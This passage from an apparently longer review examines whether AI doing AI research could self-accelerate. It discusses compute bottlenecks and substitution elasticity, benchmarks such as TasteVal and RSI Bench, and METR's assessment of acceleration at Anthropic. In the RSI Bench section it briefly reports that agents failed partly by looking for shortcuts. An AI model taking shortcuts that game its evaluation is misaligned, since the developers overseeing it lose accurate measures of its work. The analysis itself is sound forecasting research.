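Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. (In earlier formulas, σ was the noise in a test.) If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *C*^γ·*L*^(1−γ).

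An elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort when compute is fixed:

1. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative.
2. As *L* grows, the term containing *L* therefore shrinks toward zero.
3. Only the compute term remains, and *F* approaches γ^(σ/(σ−1))·*C*.

The five-day cycle is a special case with σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, so the ceiling is 0.8^(−1), or 1.25 times the current speed. The table shows how research effort, with today's level set to 1, responds to more labour when compute is fixed and γ is 0.5.

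| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

Whitfill and Wu then ask when AI research would produce explosive growth without more hardware. In their model, algorithm quality, *A*, improves at a rate proportional to *A*^φ·*F*^λ. The exponent φ captures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. Once AI can do all the research, *L* grows with *A*, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers.

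If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, φ alone would have to exceed 1, which would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for the years 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They measured how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

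Their first version counts raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The second counts *near-frontier experiments*, the number of training runs that the research compute could support at close to the size of the largest models. It gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

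The same purchases can support both conclusions because the two versions use different prices. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages while companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. That means they were substituting toward compute, so σ is above 1. The other uses the price of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest training runs grew so fast. By that measure, companies spent a larger share on compute even as it got more expensive, so they apparently couldn't replace it and σ is below 1.

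Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed every company always used one third as much compute for research as for training. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the data. With that ratio fixed, the estimate of σ depends entirely on how headcount varied with prices at a given level of training compute. The OpenAI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, 27 times the assumed ratio, though the two may define research compute differently. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

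### The case that thinking can replace compute

Sceptics of a rapid takeoff often borrow σ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch, an institute that studies AI trends, used an estimate of about 0.7 from American manufacturing. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) calculates that this value would limit AI software progress to about six times its current pace, however many brilliant AI researchers were added. Davidson considers any limit below ten times the current pace implausible, and gives several reasons to expect substitution to be easier in AI research than in manufacturing.

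Researchers with abundant time could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. A washing machine factory has no close equivalent to running a smaller experiment. Earlier sections described loops that cut their evaluations by half or more with methods of this kind, so these methods can work, at least on small problems.

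Factory estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI systems that do research may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much AI progress would speed up if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Their median answer was that progress would be six times as fast.

If better algorithms make training twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supposedly fixed supply of compute effectively grows. A sceptic could reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that their number doesn't grow this way because the frontier moves too. Davidson answers that near-frontier experiments have been getting scarcer for a decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute.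 If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

One reader adds that the formula is symmetric, so with a low σ, extra compute would also achieve little without extra labour. But the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while labour has grown by only three or four. Strong complementarity would fit that history only if compute had been extremely scarce relative to labour at the start.

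Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would matter little early in an acceleration. The table only partly supports that conclusion, because the two values of σ give similar results with ten times today's labour but differ by a factor of three with 1,000 times. Overall, Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

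### Ideas that show their worth only at full scale

Smaller experiments help only if they predict the results of larger ones. A small training run is a proxy evaluator, and in Shrestha and colleagues' image experiments, shortened runs ranged from good guides to useless ones.

For language models, the best evidence against relying on small runs comes from work by Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise. In that work, better algorithms reduced the compute needed for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. On a logarithmic scale, small runs would therefore have shown only about 44% of the progress. They could still have ranked the ideas correctly, which is mainly what a developer needs when choosing what to test next. But an idea that helps only in large models would look worthless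 in a small run, so a search that relied on small runs would discard it.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*)·*T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. If both start at 1, making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing. Raising compute tenfold as well makes capability 100 times higher. In this case, research advances would have little effect until somebody built more data centres.

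The possibility that many improvements work only at large scale also weakens Davidson's historical argument. If so, larger training runs would have kept revealing new gains even as near-frontier experiments became scarcer, and algorithmic progress would have stayed steady because compute was growing. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the past decade, because it includes no long period in which researchers kept working while the largest training runs stayed the same size.

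### When acceleration would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI progress that keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, do not grow. In their model, it occurs when the product of three quantities exceeds 1.

- **Return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year in the data they used, so the ratio is about 1.
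- **Response of capability to better algorithms.** They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which gives a value of 6.5 in the units of the model.
- **Response of research effort to capability.** This is the growth in effective research effort from one more point on the index. It is the least certain of the three.

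The third quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated its actual value from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so the average was 9% per point. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, engineers would have had to become about twelve times as productive.

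The engineers probably overestimated their gain, and labour is only one input to research, so the true figure for the period may be below 9%. But the figure is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point is increasing. In their note, Whitfill and Cunningham find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take little compute to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take much more. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that one came to need no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. Easily checked improvements may also have low ceilings. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody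 can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't yet improve hold it back.

### Whether AI gets more from each experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the skill that Davidson's argument depends on. In each of eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Every attempt could use one H100, a common data-centre chip, for up to 40 hours. The *compute multiplier* is the ratio of the times two researchers, human or model, take to reach the same score, so a model that needs 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result has a multiplier of 2.

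Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) relative to the best expert attempt on each task. Its runs cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123. If the same skill carried over to the five-day cycle, testing would take 1.7 days instead of four, and research would go 1.8 times as fast. If proposals were also instant, research would go 2.9 times as fast, compared with a limit of 1.25 times when only proposals speed up.

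The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because scores usually rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better researcher can pass the expert's final score much earlier. If scores grew as the fourth root of compute, for example, a model with a multiplier of 2.3 would score only 23% higher than the expert after the full 40 hours. Forecasts based on the multiplier will therefore show much faster progress than forecasts based on final scores.

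One side experiment tested whether more thinking can replace compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then needed 1.38 times less compute to reach the same score, but the total cost was 53% higher. The uncertainty range for the compute saving, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

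Models have also become better at predicting experimental results, which could let them skip some tests. They have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it around October 2030.

AI models still handle noise worse than people do. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more exposed to the winner's curse, the risk of choosing a change that scored best partly by luck.

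The tasks suit AI in several ways. Scoring typically takes under ten minutes and has little noise, neither of which is true of a full-size training run. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to establish the drop. They also labelled 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so 40 hours on one chip may leave little room for invention. None of the tasks test whether a method found on one chip still works in a model thousands of times larger, which sceptics doubt.

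Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into two forecasting models and describe the resulting extrapolations as naive. The first, the AI Futures Model, includes a scenario in which better research judgement alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. Adding the trend raises the probability of this scenario from 51% to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

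The second is Cunningham and colleagues' model, to which Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of better-chosen experiments. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the capabilities index, growing about 15% per point. In a fully automated laboratory, this would make acceleration self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of more capable AI researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, acceleration would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and even there only if experiments took no more than about 30% of spending. Catalini and colleagues' argument that human checking remains scarce would therefore matter a great deal, even if AI chose experiments very well.

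Both calculations assume that research judgement improves as quickly in frontier research as on a single chip. If improvements found in small runs often fail in large ones, the calculated dates are too early.

### How far agents are from the best possible result

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a benchmark with weaker results. Each of its 45 tasks, drawn from ten areas of AI development, has a working baseline and a theoretical best score, and allows up to 12 hours on an H100. An agent's score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the theoretical best that it closes on a hidden test. The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap. On pre-training tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

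Agents made more progress on infrastructure and on post-training, which refines a pre-trained model. Yi and Gosai attribute many of the failures to behaviour, such as stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and looking for shortcuts. Stopping early and testing the wrong ideas are poor uses of evaluations, so better search methods might correct them without a more capable model.

These scores are compatible with TasteVal's because Jaffe and Sherburn compare models with people, while RSI Bench compares them with an ideal that may be unattainable. A human expert, too, might close only a small part of the gap in 12 hours.

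The low pre-training scores are particularly hard to interpret. Suppose a task measures a model's prediction error, with a starting value of 3.0 and an ideal of zero. No model can predict text perfectly, so much of that gap can never close. An agent that closed 6.2% of it would lower the error to 2.81. If ten times the compute normally lowers the error by 11%, this improvement would be equivalent to using about 3.6 times the compute, a major advance. The low scores fit the expectation that AI helps least where testing is expensive, but they could also result from measuring progress against an ideal that no model can reach.

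Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived, which is reasonable if the term means AI research that needs no people. For forecasts, the rate of change may matter more than the current level. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 4.8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about a month earlier. A forecaster who expects self-improvement soon should also expect the pre-training scores to rise quickly.

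### Acceleration at Anthropic

Benchmarks don't show whether any of this speeds up a real company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at that question. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

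According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, growth has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

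METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) infers that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

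Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas, and those extra experiments also speed up progress. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. Tadepalli estimates that counting the growth in research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

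The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since AI may have been the reason for buying the compute. But they imply different things if chips run short. In Tadepalli's model, doubling progress requires doubling both labour and compute or, if compute is fixed, increasing labour 3.5-fold. The model has a σ of exactly 1. If σ were lower, progress with fixed compute would be slower still, and an acceleration that companies achieved while buying more compute would be weak evidence that they could achieve one without it. Mowshowitz's extrapolation therefore depends on either a growing supply of compute or a high σ, and METR's public evidence doesn't establish which.

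Earlier forecasts give some sense of how opinion has moved. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. The two forecasts concern different events, but both events are more plausible if METR's estimate is right.

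### Measurements that would separate the two sides

The most direct test would vary labour and compute separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of each. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, but their answers might not reveal much about σ. In the earlier table, doubling labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and no company could reliably measure such a small difference in research progress. A tenfold increase in labour would make the difference much easier to detect, since output would rise by a factor of 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and 4.3 if σ is 2. Few companies can hire ten times as many researchers for an experiment, but they could give some teams ten times as much AI labour.

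A second test would check whether small runs rank ideas the same way large runs do. A laboratory could take a few dozen ideas that AI had chosen, train a model with each at several sizes, and compare the rankings. To avoid the selection problem in Shrestha and colleagues' study, the test should include some ideas that had looked poor in the small runs. If the rankings agreed across a thousandfold difference in size, Davidson's case would be much stronger. If the best ideas at large scale were often mediocre at small scale, near-frontier experiments would be hard to replace. The largest runs would be expensive, but developers may already have many of the results from past projects.

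Companies could also publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research, and how fast each is growing. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share that goes to running those systems, although OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Figures for research compute would also help settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli.

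Measuring how research effort responds to capability requires randomised trials, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a first attempt. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours of human work to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If all research sped up by that much, the effect would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold only if the two models were less than about four points apart on the capabilities index. Testing an idea in this task only requires timing a script, so the same trial on an idea that needs a large training run would be more informative about the disputed part of the loop.
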